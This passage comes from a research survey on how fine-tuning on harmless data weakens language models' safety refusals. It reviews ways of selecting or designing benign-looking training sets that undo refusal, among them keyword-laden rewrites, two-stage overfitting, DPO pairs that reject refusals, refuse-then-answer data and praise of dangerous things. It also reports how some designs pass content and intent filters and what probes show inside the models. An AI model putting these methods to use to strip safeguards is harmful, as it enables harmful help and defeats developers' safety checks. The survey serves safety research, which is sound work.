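All five of Cao and colleagues' datasets are in English. In 2026, separate experiments with Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models used harmless data translated into nine languages. The effect on safety depended on the languages of both the training data and the test requests, and in some settings harmful compliance rose fourfold. Changes in general ability did not match changes in safety, so a model could keep its benchmark scores while its safety changed. Training in languages other than English often changed the models' internal states less than training in English did, but it tended to make them either comply or refuse too readily, and a test in English alone could miss both problems.

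Models that take spoken requests have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues cite *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh and colleagues, 2026), which found that audio models stopped refusing after benign fine-tuning, although they still detected harmful content. Roh and colleagues claimed that fine-tuning a text model also stops it from detecting harmful content, but the probe results from the 138 text models contradict this.

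### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

A few of the thousands of examples in an ordinary dataset might cause most of the weakening of refusal. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that most resemble harmful ones in how the model processes them, and measured this resemblance in two ways.

The simpler way is to compare representations. The researchers ran Llama 2 7B on each training example and recorded its internal vector at the last token of the answer. They then picked the harmless examples whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the vectors for harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

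The other way compares gradients. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how improbable a model with weights θ finds the answer in example z. Its gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If one training step on example z changes the weights from θ to θ′, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩,

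where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the brackets stand for the inner product. If the inner product is positive, training on z also makes the answer in z′ more probable.

Training on a harmless example can weaken a model's refusal of an unrelated request. Suppose a model with only two weights refuses to give a pancake recipe. The gradient of its loss on the recipe is (3, 1), and the gradient of its loss on a training example, a packing list for a camping trip, is (2, 1). The inner product of the two gradients is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the packing list lowers the loss on the recipe by about 0.07. The model becomes slightly more likely to give the recipe.

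But the same step may also make the refusal more likely. Suppose the gradient for refusing the recipe is (−1, 3). Its inner product with the packing list's gradient is 1. A birthday greeting with gradient (1, 3) has an inner product of 6 with the recipe and 8 with the refusal. The packing list (7) and the greeting (6) look about equally risky when compared only with the recipe. Subtracting the inner product with the refusal gives 6 for the packing list and −2 for the greeting, so only training on the packing list makes the recipe more likely relative to the refusal. He et al. ranked harmless examples by this difference, using average gradients for harmful answers and for refusals.

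They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of 100 examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 with the most similar representations | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 ranked highest by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
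| 100 ranked lowest by gradient | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on one hundred openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, about the same as training on the most damaging examples selected from Alpaca. Those selected examples also did more damage than all of Alpaca, but that comparison is less controlled because the model went through the small sets several times and the whole dataset only once.

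The gradient ranking needed the refusals. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, the highest-ranked examples gave a rate of 4.9% and the lowest-ranked gave 47.9%, the reverse of the expected result. Comparing representations also failed on one dataset, GSM8K, where the examples least similar to harmful ones gave a rate of 47.3% and the most similar gave 18.3%.

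#### Lists and sums

Many of the selected examples were lists, sums or unit conversions. To check whether this mattered, He and colleagues drew 100 list examples and 100 maths examples from Alpaca without using their ranking. The lists gave a rate of 39.4% and the maths examples 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples. Rewriting the answers in random examples as lists raised the rate to 55.5%. This last test is the most convincing because it kept the same questions and changed mainly the format of the answers.

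The researchers suggest that such data change how an answer begins. A model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry". The Llama-3.1 model that answered the bank-robbery request after training on Alpaca did start with a numbered list. Still, the gradients of list examples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 with those of harmful examples, compared with −0.04 for random ones. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the gradients are only faintly similar, even when the training greatly weakens refusal.

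Results for maths data conflict. After training on 100 random GSM8K problems, Llama 2 had an average attack success rate of 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points across runs, but Cao and colleagues later found almost no effect from GSM8K in seven of their eight models. The two groups used different models, and Cao and colleagues trained on many more problems and used LoRA, which changes less of the model than full training. They did not try full training on GSM8K, so their results do not show whether the model or the training method explains the difference.

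### Harmless examples that stand out

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found damaging examples without comparing them to harmful ones. They reasoned that an aligned model is adapted to safe, ordinary text, so unusual examples might push it furthest from its trained behaviour. They identified unusual examples by self-influence, the inner product of an example's gradient with itself. This estimates how much a training step on an example lowers the loss on that same example. In the two-weight model, self-influence is 5 for the packing list and 10 for the birthday greeting, so the greeting is more unusual by this measure.

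The measure was strongly biased towards short answers, and more than 90% of the examples it selected had exceptionally short ones. Training on random examples with very short answers also weakened refusal, but the models tended to reply in a few words and scored lower on a general test of answer quality. Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted the measure to favour longer answers.

Training on 100 Alpaca examples selected with the adjusted score raised Llama 2 7B's average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.47 on a 1-to-5 scale, and training on 100 Dolly examples selected the same way raised it to 3.71. Examples selected by He and colleagues' method gave 3.52 for Alpaca and 3.40 for Dolly, and openly harmful examples gave 3.55. Random examples had no clear effect, with scores of 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly. These are average judge scores, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates.

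When Guan and colleagues mixed outliers into 2,000 Dolly examples at a proportion of 1%, the model became more harmful than after training on random examples alone. A small part of an ordinary dataset could therefore cause much of its effect.

Guan and colleagues explain the effect of short answers much as He and colleagues explain the effect of lists. The model's refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer, and a very short answer contains few other tokens to train on. The two selection methods may therefore work partly because both find examples that change how answers begin, whether or not those examples resemble harmful data or are unusual in other ways.

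### Random examples can be enough

If a few unusual examples did all the damage, removing them would make an ordinary dataset safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on either 100 random Alpaca examples or the 100 that conflicted least with its safety training, using a ranking based on either He and colleagues' gradient comparison or Guan and colleagues' outlier score. They also tested two copies of the model that they had given extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Before benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for both copies. The rates afterwards, in per cent, were as follows.

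| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Random | Lowest by gradient comparison | Lowest by outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 refusal examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 refusal examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

In the paper's table, low-conflict examples weakened refusal less than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, although the introduction describes the two losses as comparable. A later passage describes the loss after high-conflict examples as comparable too, but Guo and colleagues give no rates for those examples, so their results do not show how much worse the loss would have been. They conclude more carefully that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. The figures support this, since every version of the model answered more than half of the harmful requests after training on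 low-conflict data.

The experiment is a weaker test of the two selection methods than it first appears. Guo and colleagues describe a gradient ranking that measured similarity to harmful examples only. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that this version could not rank examples reliably, and that the lowest-ranked examples were much safer when the ranking also used refusals for comparison. The other ranking uses the adjusted outlier score, which favours long answers, so its lowest-ranked examples may include many short answers, which weaken refusal for other reasons. Guo and colleagues also averaged over only two seeds, so differences of about 10 points could easily be due to chance if results vary between seeds as much as they did for Cao and colleagues.

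The results for random examples suggest that harm doesn't require specially chosen examples. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 13.0% in Llama 2 7B and 76.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Different test requests and judges may account for some of this gap, but it is very large. Selection can find the few examples that break refusals in a model that withstands random ones, but it explains much less of the damage in a model that loses its refusals after 100 random examples. He and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern when they tried their selected examples on other models, where random data did more damage and selection added less.

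The evidence supports using these rankings to reduce risk, but not to certify a dataset as safe. It also does not explain why whole datasets differ so consistently. Cao and colleagues did not select their examples, but Alpaca weakened refusal in all eight of their models and MedQA in none.

### Whether the training settings are to blame

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the reported damage to refusal comes from poor training settings. They suggest that large or erratic updates push the weights out of a region in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Smaller, steadier updates might teach the new task while keeping the weights in that region.

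They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the number of examples behind each update. Changing these settings lowered the attack success rate, measured with a phrase list, from 15.96% to 4.62%, while the quality of the model's answers on a general benchmark stayed about the same. Lower learning rates and updates based on more examples both reduced attack success. They allowed extra passes at low learning rates so that a slower run would not look safer just because the model had learned less. In one comparison, more training at a low learning rate reduced attack success from 15.56% to 8.56%.

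Keeping a running average of the weights throughout training reduced it further, to about 3%. The average changes more slowly than the weights and stays closer to the original model.

How much refusal a model loses depends partly on the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the loss worse. But they used the officially recommended settings for their main Llama 2 results, so those settings are not necessarily safe. Guan and colleagues later found that their selected examples also did less damage at lower learning rates.

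The strongest support for Kim and colleagues comes from a side effect in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. Before benign fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.6% and had an attack success rate of 6.2%. The table shows the results, in per cent, after training on Alpaca in full, with a sharpness-aware optimiser (one that looks for weights where small changes matter little), and with LoRA.

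| Method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 75.4 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Sharpness-aware | 63.3 | 68.5 | 59.6 | 35.9 |
| LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |

Full training on 5,000 ordinary examples reduced the model's general knowledge almost to the level of guessing, so no developer would want to deploy the result. Full training also used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues class as high. Such harsh training may partly explain why the model lost refusal after 100 random examples, which would make that loss weaker evidence against the selection methods than it seemed.

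The LoRA results are harder to explain this way. With 100 examples, LoRA preserved both refusal and general knowledge. With 5,000, the MMLU score fell only about three points, but the model gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the test requests. Refusal can therefore weaken badly while general knowledge stays mostly intact. The risk from LoRA also depends on the model, since the same training with 5,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

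Even with the same training settings, some harmless datasets weaken refusal more than others. Cao and colleagues used one LoRA recipe for all their datasets, and most models refused less after training on Alpaca but kept their refusals after training on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 18.46% with Alpaca but at most 0.19% with Orca, another instruction dataset, so instruction-style data does not always weaken refusal. They considered whether Orca was safer because it resembled safety training data, but judged the measured similarity of 0.013 too low to be the full explanation.

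Kim and colleagues showed that better settings can prevent much of the loss in Llama 2, an older model with unusually firm refusals, but the losses in newer models might not shrink as much. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues varied the learning rate for LoRA, so gentler training might have preserved more refusals in their experiments. Researchers could test this by lowering the learning rate on models such as Llama-3.1-8B, continuing training until they perform equally well on the new task, and then comparing their harmful compliance.

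## Harmless training sets designed to undo refusal

Several research groups have written or altered harmless data specifically to undo refusal. Ordinary datasets weaken refusal by accident, and ranking can only select examples that a dataset already contains. Many of the purpose-built datasets are meant to teach a model to answer harmless requests that it would have refused, because it may then also refuse less in general.

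*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general account of this principle. It compares the model's initial response to a training request with the answer in the training data. If the model would refuse and the training answer complies, the example teaches the model to comply instead of refusing. Harmful questions with harmful answers teach the same change, so on this account harmful and harmless data can differ only in the requests they contain.

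Suppose the pancake model wrongly refuses to explain how to mend a flat tyre, and a developer trains it to answer. The model might learn only that tyres are an acceptable subject and go on refusing recipes, or it might learn to refuse less often and start giving recipes too.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns the broader lesson only under two conditions. The transition must be large, meaning that the model initially has a strong tendency to refuse the training requests. There must also be no shortcut, their term for a surface feature that lets the model fit the new answers without changing how it refuses elsewhere.

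### Testing the two conditions with keywords

To separate the conditions, Wang and colleagues inserted words that tend to trigger refusals into ordinary instructions but kept the original harmless answers. They inserted one, two or four keywords at the start, at the end or scattered through the instruction. For a given number, the keywords were the same in all three positions. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version and tested it on 520 harmful requests, using a phrase list to judge the responses. Each cell of the table shows how often the model refused the altered instructions before training, followed by the attack success rate after training, both in per cent.

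| Position | 1 keyword | 2 keywords | 4 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 → 13 | 81 → 9 | 100 → 17 |
| End | 72 → 9 | 64 → 6 | 94 → 5 |
| Scattered | 33 → 11 | 43 → 32 | 91 → 69 |

With four keywords at the end, the model initially refused 94% of the instructions, and the success rate after training was 5%. With the four keywords scattered, it initially refused 91%, and the success rate was 69%. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by a shortcut: if the keywords always come last, the model can learn to ignore the last few words of a request, which doesn't work when they are scattered. Scattering was not enough by itself, though. A single scattered keyword caused few refusals to begin with, and the success rate reached only 11%.

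Each cell comes from a single seed. Cao and colleagues found that changing the seed could move harmful compliance by more than 25 points, so the order of the smaller figures means little. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 5% and 69%. Using a phrase list is another weakness.

The shortcut is also an inference from the results. Wang and colleagues tried to detect shortcuts before training by checking how easily a simple classifier could tell the altered instructions from the originals. The classifier could tell them apart in every keyword condition, including the one that weakened refusal most, so the check had no predictive value. For now, nobody can tell from inspecting a new dataset whether it offers a shortcut.

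Tracking a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, during training gives some further support. Keywords at the end made it answer more harmful requests early on, but this effect then largely faded, as expected if the model took some time to learn the shortcut. By the end of training, scattered keywords had the strongest effect, although it had partly faded too.

### Rewriting whole instructions

Keywords are easy to spot, so Wang and colleagues built a second dataset without them, called SafeOff. They rewrote 1,000 ordinary instructions to make the target model more likely to refuse, and again kept the original answers. Llama Guard, a content filter, flagged none of the examples, compared with 0.6% of the unaltered data.

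Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of the rewritten instructions before training and 1.9% afterwards. About two thirds of the instructions drew no refusal before training, but rewriting had still made a refusal more probable for nearly all of them. The next table shows the average harmfulness of responses to the 520 harmful requests, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
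|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| SafeOff | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

SafeOff did more damage than any of the other harmless datasets in all three models, including on two further sets of harmful requests, but much less than openly harmful data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the phrase list gave a success rate of 94%, but the average harmfulness was only 2.82, so many of the answers that contained no refusal can't have been much help. Even the top score of 5 is not always convincing. Wang and colleagues print four answers that received it, and one is a rather ordinary-sounding report on global warming, written in reply to a request for fake news that would spread panic.

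The best evidence for the first condition comes from a smaller experiment. Wang and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 100 instructions, making four training sets, and paired all four versions with the same answer. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four sets. Harmfulness after training was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the original instructions. Only the wording of the instructions differed between the sets, but this experiment also used only one seed.

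It is less clear that the direction of the change is what matters, because strangely worded instructions might damage a model whatever answers they are paired with. To try to rule this out, the researchers paired the SafeOff instructions with refusals. One version used a single fixed sentence and the other used a mixture. Neither model answered any harmful requests, but the first also refused every ordinary instruction, and the second refused 66.5% of them. A model that refuses nearly everything will pass any test of harmful compliance, so the researchers report the control as unresolved.

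They also compared changes to the weights. Across the matrices they examined, the SafeOff update had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the update from one harmful dataset and 0.30 with that from another, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for ordinary training on the same source examples. The differences were larger in the 5% of weights where SafeOff and ordinary training diverged most, but still small (0.13 versus 0.04 for the first dataset, and 0.23 versus 0.20 for the second). This is weak support for the idea that harmful and harmless data produce the same change.

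#### Mixing in ordinary data

A real customer's dataset would probably contain other material too. In one test of this on Llama-3.2-3B, Wang and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 examples and varied how many were rewritten examples from SafeOff, filling the rest with ordinary Alpaca instructions. Most of the rise in attack success came after SafeOff supplied more than 700 of the examples. The success rate was 11% with 100 SafeOff examples, 15% with 500, 30% with 700, 72% with 900 and 94% with all 1,000.

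The other test kept all 1,000 SafeOff examples and added between 500 and 2,000 dialogue summaries or maths problems. Seven of the eight mixtures still had success rates of 79% or more, while the one with 2,000 maths problems had a rate of 56%. Average harmfulness fell from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43, so the added data made answers less harmful on average even where it didn't restore refusals.

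The two tests seem to disagree. The success rate was 15% when SafeOff made up half of the data in the first test, but at least 56% when it made up only a third in the second. The first test's rate may have been lower because it used fewer rewritten examples, or because it diluted them with instructions of the same kind, which may be better than summaries or arithmetic problems at showing the model which requests to treat as usual. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and a vendor who hopes to protect a model by adding ordinary data would need to know which is right.

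### Training data that supply the refusal

SafeOff relies on requests that the model already tends to refuse. Two other designs use everyday requests, such as a question about basketball practice, and introduce the refusal through training.

In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) trained models in two stages on ten harmless questions. In the first stage, every question had the same refusal as its answer, and the model learned to refuse everything. In the second, the same questions had normal answers. The average attack success rate across ten models was 94.84%, close to the 97.25% from openly harmful data. When they skipped the first stage, the rate for Llama 2 7B fell from 92.57% to 4.42%.

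They attribute the effect to overfitting. After the first stage, small changes to the weights have large effects, and the gradients for harmless and harmful answers point in similar directions. The design also fits the principle of the refusal-to-compliance transition. A pancake model that has learned to refuse everything treats questions about recipes and tyres alike, and training on ten ordinary answers doesn't teach it to answer one and keep refusing the other.

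Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that trains on chosen and rejected answers. They needed only ten pairs, each consisting of a harmless request with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. For a request x with chosen answer c and rejected answer d, DPO minimises

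−log σ(β[log p(c | x) − log p₀(c | x) − log p(d | x) + log p₀(d | x)]),

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, β sets the scale and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls if the helpful answer becomes more probable or if the refusal becomes less probable. The model already finds the helpful answers likely, so there is little to gain there, and training mainly makes the refusal less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the helpful answer rises by 1 and that of the refusal falls by 30. The refusal then accounts for 30 of the 31 points by which the bracket has grown.

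Training made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to produce the refusals in the training pairs and also less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the pairs contained no harmful requests. The researchers also tested all four OpenAI models that supported this kind of fine-tuning in April 2026. Attack success rates were between 6% and 12% before training and rose to 59.1% for GPT-4o, 70.2% for GPT-4.1, 54.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 81.7% for GPT-4.1 nano. These are averages over single answers, not the best of several attempts. When the rejected response was text other than a refusal, the rate for GPT-4o was only 21.0%, which is good evidence that most of the effect comes from training the model not to refuse.

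The principle applies only loosely to this case. The original model would have answered most of the ten requests, so the refusal to be overcome came from the rejected responses rather than from the model's initial behavior.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the two-stage design on Llama-3.1-8B and got a success rate of 3.7%, whereas Xie and colleagues had reported 95.2% for the closely related Llama 3 8B. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Yoon and colleagues trained all the open models with the same fairly gentle settings, while Xie and colleagues stress that their design needs settings fitted to each model. With gentle training, the first stage may never have produced a model that refused everything. The gap does show that the 94.84% average is for a carefully tuned attack, and that comparing designs under one set of training settings can be unfair to some of them.

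### Refusing first and answering anyway

A model can also give harmful help while still producing refusals. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decline harmless requests on safety grounds and then answer them in the same reply. This teaches the models to continue with an answer after refusing.

The researchers split the chance of a harmful answer H to a harmful request into two parts, depending on whether the answer opens with a refusal R:

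P(H) = P(H | R) P(R) + P(H | not R) P(not R).

They compared their data with an older design, based on work by Qi and colleagues, in which harmless examples present the model as an absolutely obedient character. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent.

| Training data | P(R) | P(H given R) | P(H given not R) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 3.7 | 87.0 | 8.7 |
| Obedient character | 17.3 | 5.0 | 87.3 | 73 |
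| Refuse, then answer | 85.7 | 65 | 87.3 | 56 |

Training on the obedient character made refusals rare, but when the model did start by refusing, it still withheld the answer. After training on the refuse-then-answer data, the model refused almost as often as before but then answered anyway. The refuse-then-answer design therefore does not fit the refusal-to-compliance transition, and it can defeat defences that protect only the first words of an answer. The columns do not combine exactly because the researchers measured the two conditional rates by forcing the model to open in a particular way.

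The attack needs far more than ten examples. Kazdan and colleagues used up to 5,000 for the open models and 1,000 for two closed ones. Attack success rose from 8.6% to 57% in GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% in Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty for reporting the attack.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. They put the opening words of a refusal before otherwise normal answers, so that the model would stop connecting those words with a full refusal. They tested 13 open models with 1,000 examples and three closed models with a complete instruction dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests fell from 94% to 34%, but only to 88% when the same training examples lacked the refusal openings. Replacing the refusal openings with random words weakened the effect,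 especially in Gemma 2 2B.

Training with refusal openings did not always make models less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. On one of the three test sets, 48% of Qwen2-7B's answers were safe after training with refusal openings, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some models also lost considerable general ability, particularly in mathematics. The trained models opened their harmful answers with a refusal phrase, so a check for such phrases would have scored them as perfectly safe. The researchers avoided this problem by using models as judges.

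They offer a mathematical argument for why refusal openings should work. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the opening alone determines the model's internal state. Under their assumptions, one training step changes the states for a harmful and a harmless request by amounts that differ by at most K(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, both states change in the same way. This makes it plausible that the effect of training on harmless requests carries over to harmful ones, but the argument treats K as a constant, although K depends on gradients that may vary with the opening. The argument also does not prove that the shared change removes refusal.

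### Designs without any refusal

Other datasets weaken refusal even though they contain no refusals and no requests that the model would decline. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 harmless training answers a uniform style. Training on structured, point-by-point answers raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to 72.7%. Randomly chosen ordinary answers raised it to only 0.5% and poems to 4.9%, so a uniform style alone does not explain the increase. The result resembles He and colleagues' finding about lists, and the explanation may be the same, since many harmful answers also naturally take a step-by-step form.

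In *TrojanPraise*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) tried to reverse a model's judgment of harmful things rather than teach it to answer requests it used to refuse. Their 270 question-answer pairs teach the model an invented word that means "harmless" and then apply the word to dangerous objects and activities. Some models came to misunderstand the subjects themselves (one took killing to mean saving a life), so the researchers added neutral definitions. Attack success rates ranged from 72% to 96% across seven models, and from 66% to 87% for harmful subjects that the data had not praised.

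### Whether the designed data are benign

The praise dataset's answers call harmful things harmless, so it is not benign in the sense used here. Xie and colleagues concede this in an appendix and explain that by "benign" they mean data that pass a content filter. Two filters flagged their examples only 7 and 3 percentage points more often than ordinary data. Encoded harmful data are a different case because they contain harmful text but hide it from the filter.

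In the remaining designs, researchers did not deliberately include harmful requests or answers, though the public datasets they started from may have contained some. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10.2% of the refuse-then-answer examples, but it had also flagged 9.8% of the source data before Kazdan and colleagues altered it. Some designs still look suspicious, because a developer has no obvious reason to teach a model to refuse ten everyday questions, or to refuse a request and then carry it out. Yoon and colleagues therefore distinguish between benign content and benign apparent intent. They gave ten-example versions of several designs to OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing, and then asked five language models to look for hidden malicious intent. The table shows the range of detection rates across the five models.

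| Design | Examples flagged for intent |
|---|---|
| Obedient character | 100% |
| Refuse, then answer | 98–100% |
| Two-stage training | 62–100% |
| Preference pairs | 0–8% |

OpenAI's service also repeatedly blocked the two-stage data for the GPT-4.1 models. Nobody has reported a similar test of SafeOff. Wang and colleagues checked only its content. Some of the rewritten instructions are awkward enough that a reviewer might question their purpose.

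The preference pairs are hard to flag because a company whose assistant keeps declining harmless questions might well submit the same kind of data to fix this. In the main experiment, the chosen answers began with a slightly odd, compliant phrase, so "truly benign" is a slight overstatement. But with unprompted answers from the original model, the success rate was still 52.7% for GPT-4o and 65.3% for GPT-4.1.

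Yoon and colleagues also tested the legitimate use, reducing over-refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer helpful answers to the harmless XSTest prompts it had wrongly refused, which is a refusal-to-compliance transition in the strict sense. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, though this overstates the improvement because the test included the training prompts. Harmful compliance on a separate set of requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

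## What changes inside the model when refusal weakens

A rise in harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning doesn't show what has changed inside the model, and researchers have proposed four explanations.

The simplest possible explanation for weaker refusal is forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites what the model had learned about which requests are harmful. If so, harmful and harmless requests should produce more similar internal states, and a probe should distinguish them less accurately.

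Alternatively, the model may still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Probes should then detect harm in the request as well as before, and the change should appear somewhere in the processing between the request and the answer.

Another explanation is that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the answer. If so, fine-tuning should change the probabilities of those tokens most, and limiting that change should preserve refusal.

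The remaining explanation is that refusal may depend on a few high-curvature directions in weight space, along which small changes have large effects. Training on an unrelated task could make the weights drift along those directions, and refusal should then weaken more the farther they move.

Forgetting and a broken link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are the only two explanations that contradict each other. The link might act mainly on the first few tokens, and curvature might explain why it breaks so easily.

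### Reading a fine-tuned model with an old probe

Cao and colleagues tested for forgetting in their 138 fine-tuned models. They ran 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests through each original chat model and recorded the residual stream in every layer, at the request's last token and at the chat template's last token. For each layer and token, they fitted a probe that separated the two kinds of request. They then ran 288 new requests of each kind through the fine-tuned models and scored the resulting states with the same probes, without refitting them.

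A frozen probe, trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, shows whether the information is still represented in the same form, whereas a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would show only that it is present in some form.

One measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The original probes were already close to 1, so the researchers also measured how far apart the two groups were:

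d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores.

Retention is the fine-tuned model's d′ divided by the original model's. A retention of 1 means the old probe separates the groups as well as it did in the original model.

Suppose a probe on the pancake model scores recipe requests at 10 on average and other requests at 2, with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 6, so its d′ is 8. After fine-tuning, the average for recipe requests falls to 6 and the spread grows to 1.25, so d′ is 3.2 and retention is 0.4. If the scores follow bell curves, the probe still ranks a recipe request above another request about 99% of the time, but half of the recipe requests now fall below the threshold.

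### At the request and just before the answer

The frozen probes worked as well as before at the request's last token in all 138 models. AUROC was at least 0.9987, retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13, and the original thresholds missed at most 3% of harmful requests. This held even for a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models where refusal had weakened, the states had moved by a median of about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, but the two groups stayed just as far apart.

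At the template's last token, however, median retention was 0.38 in the models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in those that had kept it. Harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. In the weakened models, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests and never flagged a harmless one. Harmful requests still mostly ranked above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, much as in the pancake example.

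Models whose harmful compliance had risen more tended to have lower retention at the template's last token (a rank correlation of −0.87 across all the models). Individual requests followed the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the harmful requests that weakened models answered had a median position of 0.39 at this token, and those they refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 at the template's last token after training on Alpaca, but stayed at 1.01 after training on maths problems. Another harmful request fell to 0.30 and the model still refused it, so a low position makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

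Retention is useful for ranking versions of one model, but not for comparing different models. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation while its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance rose by at most 8 points.

### Other probes and unfamiliar requests

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and requests. The table shows median retention for models whose refusal weakened and for models that kept refusing.

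| Probe | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, nonlinear | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen, unfamiliar requests | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe raised retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67 in the weakened models. Part of the loss therefore comes from a change in how the model represents the information, but the refitted linear probe could not recover the rest.

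The last row is a control, using probes that detected whether a request was longer than usual, which has nothing to do with harm. These probes also got worse at the template's last token, so fine-tuning evidently changes this token in general. But their retention was much less closely related to whether a model still refused. In all eight original models, every version that lost refusal had lower retention for harmfulness than every version that kept it. For length, this was true in only two.

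The unfamiliar requests came from collections that the researchers had not used to fit the probes. Even in the original models, AUROC at the request's last token was only 0.83 to 0.96 on these requests, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless ones sounded harmful. The near-perfect separation in the main test was therefore partly due to differences between the collections, such as style. In the weakened models, retention at the request's last token was 0.84, so we can't claim that nothing changes there for requests in general. The loss just before the answer was still much larger.

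The distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that survives fine-tuning may also have little to do with safety training, since Weng and colleagues could already detect harmfulness in base models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same in three base models, with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models made from them. A classifier based only on which words a prompt contained reached about 0.84. The probe results are good evidence that benign fine-tuning preserves this distinction, but the model had mostly learned it in pretraining.

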